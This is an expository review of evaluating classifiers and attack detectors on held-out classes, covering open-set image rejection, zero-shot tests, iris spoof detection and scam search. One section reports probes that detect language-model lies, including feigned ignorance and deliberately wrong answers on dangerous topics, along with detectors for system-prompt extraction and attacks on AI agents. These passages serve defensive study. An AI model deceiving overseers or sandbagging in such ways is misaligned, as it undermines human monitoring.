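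Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC is arithmetic. AUROC compares every known item with every new one, so it is an average over the known items, including the mislabelled ones. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) calculated it separately for the two groups. With the maximum softmax probability, the AUROC was 0.907 for correctly labelled known images and 0.677 for mislabelled ones, which, like new images, tend to have low probabilities. At 76% accuracy, the weighted average is 0.85. If accuracy rose to 90% and nothing else changed, the average would rise only to 0.88. With GRAM, a score that uses statistics from many layers of the network, both groups had an AUROC of 0.897, so a change in accuracy alone would not affect the average.

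Work since 2025 has found that the correlation weakens or vanishes among strong classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports results for 54 models of many designs. AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy among the weak and middling models. Above about 75% accuracy, AUROC on new classes varied much more, and the pretraining data mattered more.

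Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 rejection scores on 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, that differed only in how they had been trained, using eight sets of outside images. Among versions no more accurate than the original network (76%), the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Among more accurate versions it was −0.08, and across all versions it was 0.04. Some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending two training images into one, also compress the features, so known and outside images overlap more.

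These results conflict less than they seem to. The ResNets in the earlier comparison differed in size, whereas these differed in training recipe, and the two ways of gaining accuracy may affect rejection differently. The improved TinyImageNet baseline also started from very low accuracy, where both sets of results show rejection improving as accuracy rises. However, the results do not support the general rule that any gain in accuracy improves rejection. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the pairing of training recipe and rejection score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

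Leave-one-class-out tests add a complication because each fold changes both the known classes and the new one. In the seizure test, the fold with the highest accuracy on the known types had the lowest AUROC under one scoring rule, and the fold with the lowest accuracy had the highest AUROC. The samples were small, so these differences could be noise, but there is a plausible explanation. The most accurate fold held out a "non-specific" type, a label doctors use when nothing in the recording points to a narrower one. Removing a vague class may make the remaining classes easier to tell apart, while the vague class itself is hard to recognize as new.

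### Adding an "unknown" label

Instead of setting a threshold, a tester can add a "none of these" label and train the classifier to give it to examples from outside classes. These outside classes must be different from the held-out ones, as in the six-part split.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) found that most of the methods it covers worked well on outside classes that had appeared in training but tended to do poorly on those that had not. An "unknown" label that works on outside classes seen in training may therefore have become just another known class.

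van den Bergh and colleagues compared the extra label with two other methods that train on outside examples. Those two push the features of outside images towards zero, so that small features signal an unknown class. On small benchmarks with four known classes from CIFAR-10, all three methods beat ordinary training, by up to 5.9 percentage points on the area under the CCR curve.

On the hardest ImageNet version, where the outside training classes closely resembled the known ones, the two methods that shrink features mostly fell below the baseline because they also shrank the features of similar known classes. This failure had not appeared on the small benchmarks. The researchers reproduced it with handwritten digits, using outside examples that look like a 1 or a 9. The CCR for the digit 1 fell to between 58% and 89%, while digits without a lookalike stayed above 96%. The extra label avoided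 the problem and, combined with a score that accounts for feature size, gained up to 8.3 points on the hardest ImageNet version.

### Naming the held-out class

If a zero-shot test holds out one class and lets the classifier choose only among held-out classes, only one answer is possible, so even a program that ignores its input scores 100%. For the test to be meaningful, the classifier must also be able to choose the classes it was trained on.

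With several held-out classes the traditional test is at least a real one, but it can still be misleading. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, argued that a system in use will meet known classes as well, probably more often than new ones. In generalised zero-shot testing, the test data come from both and the classifier chooses among all the labels. They tried this on the collection of 50 kinds of animal described by attributes, with 40 known and 10 held out. The best of their five methods on the traditional test had these accuracies:

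| Test images | Labels on offer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out animals | The 10 held-out names | 73.4% |
| Held-out animals | All 50 names | 0.4% |
| Known animals | The 40 known names | 81.0% |
| Known animals | All 50 names | 81.0% |

Adding the known animals' names to the allowed answers did not lower accuracy on the known animals, but accuracy on the held-out ones fell drastically. The classifier could tell the held-out animals apart from each other, but it gave nearly all of them the name of a known animal. Another method's accuracy on the held-out animals fell less, from 63.7% to 9.5%.

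Chao and colleagues explain this as a bias in the scores. The network learns the score for "dog" from labelled pictures and never sees a raccoon as an example of what is not a dog. The score for "raccoon" comes only from a description. The known labels therefore tend to have higher scores on everything. The remedy they propose, calibrated stacking, subtracts a fixed amount γ from the score of every known class before picking the highest:

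answer = the class c with the largest value of f_c(x) − γ × [1 if c is known, otherwise 0]

Suppose a raccoon picture scores 0.60 for dog and 0.50 for raccoon. The classifier answers "dog" when γ = 0, but subtracting a γ of 0.20 lowers the dog score to 0.40 and changes the answer to "raccoon". The same γ also mislabels a dog picture that scores 0.65 for dog and 0.50 for raccoon. A very large γ rules out all the known labels, which reproduces the traditional zero-shot test, and a very negative one gives an ordinary closed-set classifier. Trying every γ in between produces a curve of accuracy on known classes against accuracy on held-out ones, and the area under the curve summarises the trade-off.

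To summarize results at a single setting, researchers generally use the harmonic mean of the accuracies on known and held-out classes, just as the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The ordinary average would reward a classifier that ignores the held-out classes, since 81.0% and 0.4% average to about 41%. Their harmonic mean is 0.8%. For 80% and 20%, the harmonic mean is 32% and the ordinary average is 50%. Xian, Schiele and Akata used the harmonic mean in *Zero-Shot Learning* to rank 13 methods over five datasets. A method called ConSE had the best average rank on known classes but the worst on held-out classes and on the harmonic mean.

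Even when the classifier may choose from all the labels, a test with one held-out class can't fully measure how well it names new classes. If "raccoon" is the only new label, choosing it amounts to deciding that the input is none of the known animals. Chao and colleagues show that calibrated stacking is equivalent to a rejection rule whose novelty score is the highest score for a new label minus the highest score for a known one. The description of the new class may make the decision more accurate, but the tester has to hold out at least two classes to test whether the classifier can tell one new class from another.

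With a language model, the description can be ordinary prose. The user writes the instructions in the prompt, and the model answers without retraining. *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* (Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker, 2024) gives the example of a model that can classify a sentence as positive or negative when prompted, even if nobody trained it for that task.

The same points apply when the prompt defines a new category. For example, a moderation system might have labelled examples of spam, harassment and fraud, and a new category defined as "impersonation: the sender pretends to be a particular real person or organisation". If the prompt asked only whether a message fits this definition, the result would not show whether the system can still apply its other labels. A fuller test would offer all four categories and include messages from each. Many impersonators are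 also committing fraud, so the definitions would have to specify which label takes priority. Otherwise, the score would partly reflect disagreement about what the labels mean. The tester could then repeat the test with the name "impersonation" but no definition, to see how much the definition contributes.

### Testing the features alone

Dyballa and colleagues ignored the output labels and tested how well the features of six image networks separate held-out classes. They retrained each network on 15 classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and held out five kinds of flower: sunflowers, tulips, orchids, poppies and roses. They chose flowers because the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, and they found no flower species among its standard 1,000 classes.

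They then ran the flower pictures through the networks and measured how well the features separated the species, in two main ways. First, they had a standard program divide the pictures into five clusters without using labels, and scored how well the clusters matched the real species, from 0 for no relation to 1 for an exact match. Second, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the frozen features of 500 labelled pictures and tested it on 360 others.

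All six networks were 92% to 97% accurate on their known classes. Cluster scores were 0.71 to 0.84 for the known classes but 0.04 to 0.26 for the flowers. Linear probes named 67% to 90% of the flowers correctly, compared with 20% for guessing, so the features contained information about the flowers, but extracting it required labelled examples. Adding flower labels later from a few hundred examples therefore looks fairly promising, but discovering the species in unlabelled pictures does not.

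Accuracy on the known classes was again a poor predictor of how well a network separated the held-out classes. Swin and CvT were both 95% accurate on the known classes, but their probes scored 67% and 80% on the flowers. As training went on and accuracy rose, the separation of the held-out classes often levelled off, and in most networks it fell at least once.

The results also depended on which layer the researchers examined. ViT separated the flowers best in its early layers, less than a third of the way through the network, while Swin separated them best at the end. Examining only the last layer can miss information that the network computed and then discarded.

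In a second experiment, the networks learned to identify 15 Chinese calligraphers from their writing, and five others were held out. The cluster scores for the held-out calligraphers were much higher, between 0.50 and 0.78, and the probes were 93% to 97% accurate. The features that distinguish some calligraphers evidently also distinguish others, which was less true of the photographs.

These scores measure how well the held-out classes separate from each other. They don't measure whether the flowers lie apart from the known classes, as they must for the classifier to reject them. This version of the test also requires at least two held-out classes. With only one, the tester has to include the known classes and measure whether the new class forms its own group among them.

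## Do detectors recognise a new kind of attack or abuse?

A detector can classify a new kind of attack correctly, because "attack" is already one of its labels and only the type is new. Whether it does depends on what it learned to treat as a sign of an attack.

Suppose a detector for an iris scanner trains on live eyes, eyes printed on paper and eyes wearing patterned contact lenses. Printers leave dots and the lenses have repeating patterns, so a network could score almost perfectly by looking for these marks and labelling everything else "live". It would accept a glass eye, which has neither mark. Another network might have learned some property that only living eyes have, and it would catch the glass eye. Both networks could do equally well on an ordinary test, which contains only the kinds of eye used in training, so the difference would show up only if the test included glass eyes that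 had been left out of training.

Ideally, the test changes only whether the detector trained on the class in question. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) does this for six families of attack on computer networks, keeping the network and the recorded features the same.

### Seven kinds of fake or altered eye

Boyd, Speth and colleagues (2022), in *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, ran a test of this kind on iris scanners. They combined 26 public datasets with about 150,000 new images and removed duplicates, which left 458,790 images. Of these, 399,053 show ordinary live eyes. The rest show patterned contact lenses (27,372 images), paper printouts (16,393), printouts of eyes wearing such lenses (1,899), computer-generated irises (10,000), eyes of dead people (2,259), diseased eyes (1,537) and plastic or glass eyes (277).

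They tested five detectors in three ways. The first was a closed-set test, a five-part cross-validation with the same mix of types in each part. In the second, they trained on the whole collection and tested on 12,432 outside images, the test set of a competition. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020), by Das, McGrath and colleagues, describes that competition. Except for 81 pictures of eyes shown on an e-reader, the attack images in that set belong to types in the training data, but they come from new sources. In the third test, they retrained the detectors with each of the seven types left out in turn, then tested them on the missing type together with the competition's 5,331 live eyes.

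One of the detectors, D-NetPAD, is a standard image network that gives each eye a score from 0 to 1. Boyd and colleagues tried it with two thresholds. These are the results for the version they call D-NetPAD2, which uses the threshold its designers had published:

| Test | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All types known, same sources | 0.18% | 0.06% |
| Nearly all types known, new sources | 12.08% | 0.90% |
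| Paper printouts held out | 75.10% | 0.92% |

The false alarm rates in the last two rows are almost the same, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the jump in misses. The two rows cover different attacks, since 61% of the attack images in the competition data are contact lenses, but the contrast is even larger for contact lenses alone. Even if every miss in the second test had been a contact lens, D-NetPAD2 would have missed only about 20% of them. When Boyd and colleagues held contact lenses out of training, the detector missed 99.80% of them.

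The other detectors did no better. Across six detector versions (two of them D-NetPAD) and seven held-out types, Boyd and colleagues found a miss rate below 50% in only four of 42 results. Two of those four came from a detector that also flagged more than 98% of live eyes, so it hardly distinguished attacks from live eyes.

Boyd and colleagues also fed the scores of three detectors into a support vector machine, and the version that did worst in the closed-set test missed the fewest held-out attacks. It missed 20% of held-out printouts, whereas the version with the lowest closed-set miss rate missed 85%. They conclude that closed-set results are a bad way to choose a detector for new attacks. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence, because the first version wrongly flagged 10% of live eyes and the second only 0.4%. With a lower threshold, the second version might have caught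 about as many attacks as the first.

### How accuracy misleads

Every round of the held-out test used 5,331 images of live eyes, but the number of attack images ranged from 277 to 27,372. A program that calls every image live would detect no attacks, yet its accuracy would be 95.1% (5,331 out of 5,608) with plastic and glass eyes held out and 16.3% (5,331 out of 32,703) with contact lenses held out.

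D-NetPAD2's accuracy has the same defect. (The miss rate for plastic and glass eyes follows from its accuracy and false alarm rate.)

| Held-out type | Attack images | Accuracy, calling everything live | Accuracy, D-NetPAD2 | Miss rate, D-NetPAD2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic and glass eyes | 277 | 95.1% | 97.2% | 38% |
| Printouts of contact lenses | 1,899 | 73.7% | 74.0% | 98% |
| Paper printouts | 16,393 | 24.5% | 43.1% | 75% |
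| Contact lenses | 27,372 | 16.3% | 16.4% | 99.8% |

High accuracy can hide a detector's failure to catch attacks. D-NetPAD2 caught about a quarter of ordinary printouts and almost none of the printouts of contact lenses, yet its accuracy was much higher on the contact lens printouts. A detector with 97.2% accuracy let through more than a third of the fake eyes.

Boyd and colleagues report miss rates, but in their conclusions they also compare detectors by the number of held-out types on which accuracy falls below 50%. D-NetPAD2 has three such types, the same number as the program that labels everything as live.

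Averaging the miss rate and the false alarm rate avoids the problem, because the do-nothing program then gets an error of 50% whatever the share of attacks in the test. The iris competitions rank entries by this average. The mix of attack types can still affect the score, as the 2023 competition showed.

### What later iris tests found

*Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with eight entries from three teams and two winners. Of the 6,832 attack images in the test, 6,000 were irises made by StyleGAN, a program that generates realistic pictures. A team from the Fraunhofer institute won when every image counted equally, with an average error of 37.31%, and a team from Beijing won when every attack type counted equally, with 22.15%. The Beijing entry flagged almost no live eyes as attacks but missed about 95% of the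 StyleGAN irises. The Fraunhofer entry missed 30% to 53% of the StyleGAN irises and flagged 35% of live eyes.

The organisers then ran their own experiment, which isolates the effect of a missing type better than the three tests by Boyd and colleagues. They trained four standard networks without StyleGAN images and again with 22,997 of them (plus as many extra live eyes). They trained each network with and without random alterations to the training pictures, which gave four versions of each, and tested all versions on the same images. The versions trained without StyleGAN images missed between 87% and nearly 100% of the StyleGAN irises, although their training data included 10,000 synthetic irises made by a different method. Of the eight versions trained with StyleGAN images, seven missed at most 2.7% and the eighth missed up to 11%. The two DenseNet versions in this group missed at most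 0.55%, with a false alarm rate below 0.5%.

So a network that had examples of the fakes detected them easily, but people did not. Tinsley and colleagues showed the test images to 300 volunteers, who missed about half of the better StyleGAN irises and flagged 38% of the live eyes as fake.

Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* reports that the winning company's detector at the 2025 competition was 99.99% accurate in catching modern patterned contact lenses. Irises blended by software and conditions like those of real payments remained difficult. The contact-lens result doesn't contradict the 99.80% miss rate from 2022, because patterned lenses are a familiar attack and a company that sells iris scanners has presumably trained on many of them.

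The newest test with held-out types still finds high miss rates. Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*, set the threshold to flag 1% of live eyes. A DenseNet trained on all attack types missed 0.68% of attacks. When they held out one type at a time, the average miss rate was 77.8%, ranging from 23% for printouts of contact lenses to 99% for plastic and glass eyes. The two averages aren't strictly comparable. The first network trained on 20,000 images and the others drew on a collection of only 765, which may explain some of the gap.

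Dowling and colleagues mainly wanted to improve detection of new attacks. They recorded where people looked when judging an iris image, and during training they penalised the network for relying on other parts of the image. The best version used people's first glances, with stray eye movements removed. It cut the average miss rate to 67%, and the miss rate for held-out printouts from 55% to 19%. This is real progress, but a scanner that misses two thirds of new attacks still offers little protection.

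*Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience* (2026) reports that the features of large general-purpose image networks already group many iris attacks by type, without any training on the task. Dowling and colleagues therefore tried one of these networks, SigLIP2. With three different classifiers on top of its features, the average miss rate was between 77% and 82%, no better than the plain DenseNet. A new type of attack can form a separate group and still fall on the "live" side of the boundary that a classifier learned from other types.

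### Scam categories held out of a search tool

*LOKI* (Paudel and Stringhini, 2025) used the same design for online scams, with better results. LOKI ranks search queries by how many scam sites they are likely to return, so that a separate classifier can check those sites. For example, "double my bitcoin quickly" returned 6 scam sites among 20 results on Bing, while "safe ways to buy bitcoins" returned 2.

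Paudel and Stringhini trained LOKI in two stages. First, a "teacher" network learned to predict a query's share of scam sites from the query and descriptions of its search results. Then a "student" network learned to match the teacher from the query alone, because fetching results for every candidate query would be slow and expensive. Paudel and Stringhini held out each of five scam categories in turn and took the 20 queries in that category that LOKI ranked highest. The table gives the average share of scam sites among the results of those queries. The rules in the second column pick queries by a simple property, such as containing a price word or attracting few advertisers. DistilBERT is a small language model trained on the queries without the teacher.

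| Held-out category | Best simple rule | DistilBERT | LOKI | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and fashion | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Cryptocurrency and money | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Adult sites and gambling | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Medical and pharmacy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Pets and animals | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

LOKI beat DistilBERT in all five categories and reached between 63% and 87% of the best possible score. On shopping it only tied with the best rule, but the rules had an advantage because the table shows whichever one did best in the held-out category. Someone facing a new category wouldn't know which rule to pick. Word lists also don't carry over well between categories. In the medical category, the words that marked scam-heavy shopping queries, such as "cheap", "free" and "sale", found a share of 0.18, compared with 0.23 for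 the medical category's own words.

The held-out categories were not completely unseen, because Paudel and Stringhini chose the best version of the teacher using 10% of the held-out category's test data, and the student started from that teacher. They also don't report how LOKI does on a category that it trained on, so we can't tell from the table how much worse it does when that category is left out. And since LOKI ranks queries, it has no miss rate to compare with those of the iris detectors. An analyst can use a ranking even if some of the top queries are useless, whereas a border gate has to decide about each eye.

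### New kinds of lie and new text generators

Researchers have also built detectors for lies told by language models. A common kind is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal features while it answers. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes for the model Mistral Small 3.1 on labelled honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. This is a harder test than leaving out one type, because all four kinds were new to the probes.

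The average AUROC of the six methods was between 0.41 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The averages conceal big differences between the kinds of lie. These are the results for the simplest probe, reading a layer about two thirds of the way through the model:

| Kind of lie | AUROC | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading a user of something false about itself, on instruction | 0.84 | 99% |
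| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% |
| Choosing wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects | 0.31 | 76% |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0% |

An AUROC of 0.13 is far below chance, so the probe did pick up a difference between lies and honest answers, but it usually scored honest answers as more likely to be lies. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.87, but nobody could know to reverse them without labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

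The probe in the third row flagged 76% of the lies, but it must also have flagged at least 58% of the honest answers. This follows from its AUROC of 0.31, because AUROC can't be lower than the share of lies flagged multiplied by the share of honest answers not flagged.

To test whether these lies were detectable, Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last answer had been deceptive and applied a probe to its features at that point. The probe had an average AUROC of 0.41 when trained on other lies, and 0.93 when trained on half of the test dataset and tested on the other half. They describe the second figure as an optimistic upper bound, because the two halves share the style and setting of their prompts as well as the kind of lie. Still, the result resembles the StyleGAN one, in that the features contained the information needed for detection but a detector trained on other types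 did not use it.

One response is to use a different probe for each type of deception instead of a universal detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the best single probe improved on the baseline AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108, although that second figure depends on choosing probes after seeing the results. This approach makes sense for an organisation that knows which types of deception it is worried about, but it offers little help with a type that nobody has thought of.

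Detectors of machine-written text face a new source of text whenever a company releases a new model. *MD-ProTector* (2026) describes the usual test, which leaves one family of text generators out of training at a time. In a related test, *READER* (2026) used text from four models absent from training, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reports that trained detectors became much less accurate when either the generator or the kind of writing changed.

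### Cases where detectors did well

Some detectors do catch held-out types. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector of prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, holding out each of four attack families in turn. The detector caught 99.98% of the held-out prompts on average and raised no false alarms in any round. All four families have the same goal, so they may share many features that ordinary prompts lack. The attack prompts may also differ from the harmless ones in some incidental way, which the scores alone can't rule out.

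Results for attacks on computer networks fall in between. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) used the standard NSL-KDD dataset to compare attack types that were in the training data with types that were not. Accuracy was 19 to 23 percentage points lower on the new types. The paper attributes the whole gap to novelty because both figures come from the same processing steps, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the new types are harder to detect. To check, the researchers would have to add those types to the training data and test again, as Tinsley and colleagues did with StyleGAN.

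*VX-One* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a test that held out each of nine families of network attack in turn. Four detectors trained on the other eight families had median AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99. All four did worse on fuzzing, in which an attacker bombards a program with malformed input to find flaws, and the best AUROC was 0.87. According to *VX-One*, fuzzing leaves no distinctive trace in the statistics of a single connection. If so, better training on the same data won't help much.

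### Should a detector train on attacks at all?

All the detectors so far learned from both attacks and harmless inputs, which is called two-class training. One-class training uses only harmless examples, and the detector flags whatever differs from them too much. Its appeal is that the boundary doesn't depend on any particular attack, so all attacks are equally "held out" and the detector can't come to rely on printer dots.

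The iris results give this idea some indirect support. Networks trained on two classes accepted nearly all StyleGAN irises as live, even though these differed detectably from live ones, and the deception probes scored some lies as more honest than the truth. In both cases, what the detector learned from known attacks was useless or harmful for detecting new ones.

However, direct comparisons mostly favour two-class training. *VX-One* includes a one-class method that measures how far a connection lies from the average of harmless traffic. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.87 across the nine held-out families, well below the medians of the detectors trained on other attacks. Even logistic regression, a simple two-class method, scored 0.78 to 0.96. Boyd and colleagues review earlier work on irises in which Sequeira and colleagues argued for one-class training because nobody can model attacks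 of an unknown type, but their one-class detector made more errors than the two-class one. The results varied with the attack and the features, and Boyd and colleagues call them inconclusive.

Boyd and colleagues also designed a detector that combines the two approaches. Its first part learns to compress and reconstruct images of live eyes only, and its second part learns to tell live eyes from attacks using the compressed versions. It missed 80.92% of held-out printouts, while D-NetPAD2 missed 75.10% at nearly the same false alarm rate. Learning about live eyes first did not help here, but the second part still trained on known attacks, which may have made the detector more likely to miss new kinds.

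One-class methods probably did poorly because inputs vary in many ways unrelated to attacks. Iris images differ in lighting and focus, and network connections differ in length and time of day. A one-class detector is trained without attacks, so it can't learn which differences matter and may rate a blurred live eye as more abnormal than a sharp printout. Training on known attacks teaches a detector some of the differences that matter, which helps it recognise new attacks that share features with the old ones. This seems to have helped with most of the network attacks, but not with StyleGAN irises.

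A system can also run both kinds of detector and flag an input if either one does. If each has a false alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate is at most 2%, which may be acceptable where a missed attack would do serious harm. The one-class detector is worth including only if, at its 1% false alarm rate, it catches enough attacks that the other detector misses, and an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.87 isn't enough to determine whether it does.

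The usual test, if anything, favours one-class detectors. Their main weakness is flagging new kinds of harmless input, and a test that holds out only attacks contains none. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses a stricter design for detecting attacks on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer. Each of its seven rounds holds out one family of attacks along with the harmless sessions recorded on the same machines, so the detector is tested on unfamiliar harmless activity as well as an unfamiliar attack.

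## How much does it matter which class is held out?

The result of a leave-one-class-out test depends heavily on how much the held-out class resembles the classes in the training data. A close resemblance makes the test harder for a classifier that should reject the new class, but easier for a detector that should recognise a new attack.

A classifier trained on dogs, frogs and birds to reject unfamiliar-looking inputs will probably reject a goldfish more often than a wolf, because a wolf looks much like a dog. Bahavan and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for a classifier's tendency to confuse new classes with the known ones they resemble, often with high confidence. The problem gets worse if the classifier relies on features that several classes share, such as backgrounds or textures.

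Mistaking a held-out attack for a known one helps an attack detector. The classifier of malware addresses was wrong to mistake emotet for ramnit because it should have reported a new algorithm. If it had only needed to label the addresses as malicious or not, the same mistake would have given the right answer.

How easily a detector catches a new attack also depends on how closely the attack resembles harmless inputs. The attack is easy to catch if, in the features the detector uses, it is closer to the known attacks than to the harmless examples. The networks that mistook StyleGAN irises for live eyes did so even though they had trained on other synthetic irises.

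### Easy and hard splits in the Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to measure how the similarity between held-out and known classes affects rejection. Its four parts cover birds, cars, aircraft and ImageNet classes. Within each part, the classifier and its known classes stay the same while the held-out classes change from easy to hard, so any difference in score must come from the held-out classes.

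The bird part uses a dataset of 200 species in which every picture has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For each species i, Vaze and colleagues calculated how often each attribute appears in its pictures. This gives a list of 312 numbers, m_i. The similarity of two species is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

S_ij = (m_i · m_j) / (|m_i| × |m_j|)

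Suppose there were only three attributes, a hooked bill, a yellow breast and webbed feet, and a known species had the frequencies 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. A held-out species with 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 would have a similarity of 0.99 to it. Another with 0.1, 0.9 and 0 would have a similarity of 0.16. (These numbers are invented.)

Vaze and colleagues ranked the held-out species by difficulty, counting a species as harder the more it resembled its most similar known species. They then divided the held-out species into 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard. They also tried a million random choices of the 100 known species and kept the one that made the held-out species hardest.

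For aircraft, Vaze and colleagues graded difficulty using the labels themselves, which form a tree of manufacturers, families and variants, such as Airbus, A330 and A330-200. The classifier is trained on 50 variants. A held-out variant is easy if none of the 50 shares its manufacturer, medium if at least one shares its manufacturer but none shares its family, and hard if at least one shares its family. Cars are graded in a similar way from their names. The hardest held-out cars have the same make, model and body type as a car in training and differ only in year. Vaze and colleagues admit that the car splits are the most troublesome, because cars with similar names don't always look similar.

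ImageNet also has a tree of categories, in which an elephant is a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. Vaze and colleagues used the standard 1,000 classes as the known ones. For every other class, they added up the lengths of the paths through the tree to all the known classes. They sorted the classes by this total and selected 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard ones.

These are the AUROCs for an ordinary classifier that uses the maximum logit as its familiarity score. The hard column for birds and aircraft includes the medium classes.

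| Dataset | Known classes | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.787 | 0.728 |

For birds, the chance that a random picture from a held-out class looks more familiar to the classifier than a random picture from a known class rises from 11.7% to 20.7%. The effect is smaller on ImageNet, perhaps because the split was built by adding up distances between classes. This method treats a held-out class as distant if it closely resembles one known class but is far from the other 999, although the one similar class may be enough to cause mistakes.

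Vaze and colleagues also report average precision, which is the share of rejections that are correct, averaged over the possible thresholds. For birds, it was 0.67 on the easy species, 0.58 on the medium and 0.47 on the hard. Random scores would give about 0.25 in all three cases, so differences in the number of pictures don't explain the decline.

Newer methods raise the scores but haven't closed the gap. The comparison of training methods by Bahavan and colleagues, described earlier for the easy birds, also covers the hard ones:

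| Training method | AUROC, easy species | AUROC, hard species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.832 | 0.740 |
| Contrastive | 0.885 | 0.754 |
| SpHOR | 0.917 | 0.833 |

Standard training scores about the same on the easy species as SpHOR does on the hard ones. Someone who compared two papers without checking their splits could conclude that one method was better when it had only been tested on easier species.

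An improvement on easy classes may also fail to carry over to hard ones. When Bahavan and colleagues added slightly softened target labels to a basic version of SpHOR, the average AUROC over birds, cars and aircraft rose from 0.869 to 0.902 on the easy classes but went from 0.794 to 0.791 on the hard ones.

### Openness

Researchers have often used openness, a measure that Scheirer and colleagues proposed, to describe how difficult an open-set test is. At least two other formulas share the name, and the three give very different values for the usual split of six known classes and four held out.

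- Dhifli and Diallo divide the number of held-out classes by the number of all classes: 4/10 = 0.40.
- Scheirer and colleagues count the known classes again as targets to be identified: 1 − √(2 × 6 / (10 + 6)) = 0.13. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) uses this version.
- Schlachter, Liao and Yang (2019), in *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting*, leave out the factor of two and the targets: 1 − √(6/10) = 0.23. Bahavan and colleagues do the same.

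The same test can therefore have an openness of 0.23 in one paper and 0.13 in another. Even when papers use the same formula, openness is a poor guide to difficulty. The next table compares openness with the AUROCs that Vaze and colleagues obtained with the maximum logit on four standard tests. In the second and third rows, the known classes are four kinds of vehicle from CIFAR-10, and the held-out classes are animals from CIFAR-100.

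| Known / held-out classes | Dhifli and Diallo | Scheirer and colleagues | Schlachter and colleagues | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 4, CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.936 |
| 4 / 10, vehicles and animals | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.979 |
| 4 / 50, vehicles and animals | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.965 |
| 20 / 180, TinyImageNet | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.830 |

The test with 50 held-out animals is the most open by all three formulas, yet it has the second-highest AUROC. Its held-out classes, such as bees, don't look much like known classes such as trucks, whereas the random split in the first row can put cats among the known classes and dogs among the held-out ones. The four tests also use different known classes, so the table can't isolate the effect of openness.

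On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of held-out classes by keeping the classifier fixed and drawing first 1,000 and then 10,000 held-out classes at random. The tenfold increase lowered the AUROC by about 0.006, roughly a tenth of the difference between the easy and hard splits.

If all held-out classes have the same number of images, their combined AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs. A random draw of 10,000 classes should have about the same average as a random draw of 1,000, which is why the effect is so small. The remaining difference may be chance. Adding classes lowers the AUROC only if the new ones are harder than the old ones.

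Two other experiments seem to disagree about the effect of openness. Schlachter and colleagues trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested with between 20 and 200 classes from other datasets, and all three of their methods stayed stable. In *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained on 15 CIFAR-100 classes. As they increased the number of held-out classes from 15 to 85, the accuracy of an ordinary classifier fell rapidly.

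Schlachter and colleagues used a measure that gives known and new inputs equal weight, whereas Huang and colleagues used plain accuracy, which depends on the mix of the two. If every class has the same number of images, the share of new images rises from 50% with 15 held-out classes to 85% with 85. This change could explain at least part of the fall in accuracy that Huang and colleagues found.

### Holding out each class in turn

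The Semantic Shift Benchmark compares groups of classes, so it can't show how much individual classes differ. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate result for every class in CIFAR-10 and in ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes.

The task is anomaly detection, or spotting inputs that differ from normal ones. The CIFAR-10 experiment merged nine classes into one "normal" class and held out the tenth as the anomaly. The detector only has to give pictures from the held-out class higher abnormality scores than new pictures from the other nine, so it doesn't need to tell those nine apart.

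One of their methods is a plain two-way classifier that learns to separate the normal pictures from a large collection of random outside images. Another uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs, without further training. CLIP compares each picture with the caption "a photo of a" followed by each normal class name, and with "a photo of something". The better the picture matches the last caption relative to the others, the higher its abnormality score.

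The last column of the table comes from a different design, called one-versus-rest, in which a single class is normal and the other nine are anomalies.

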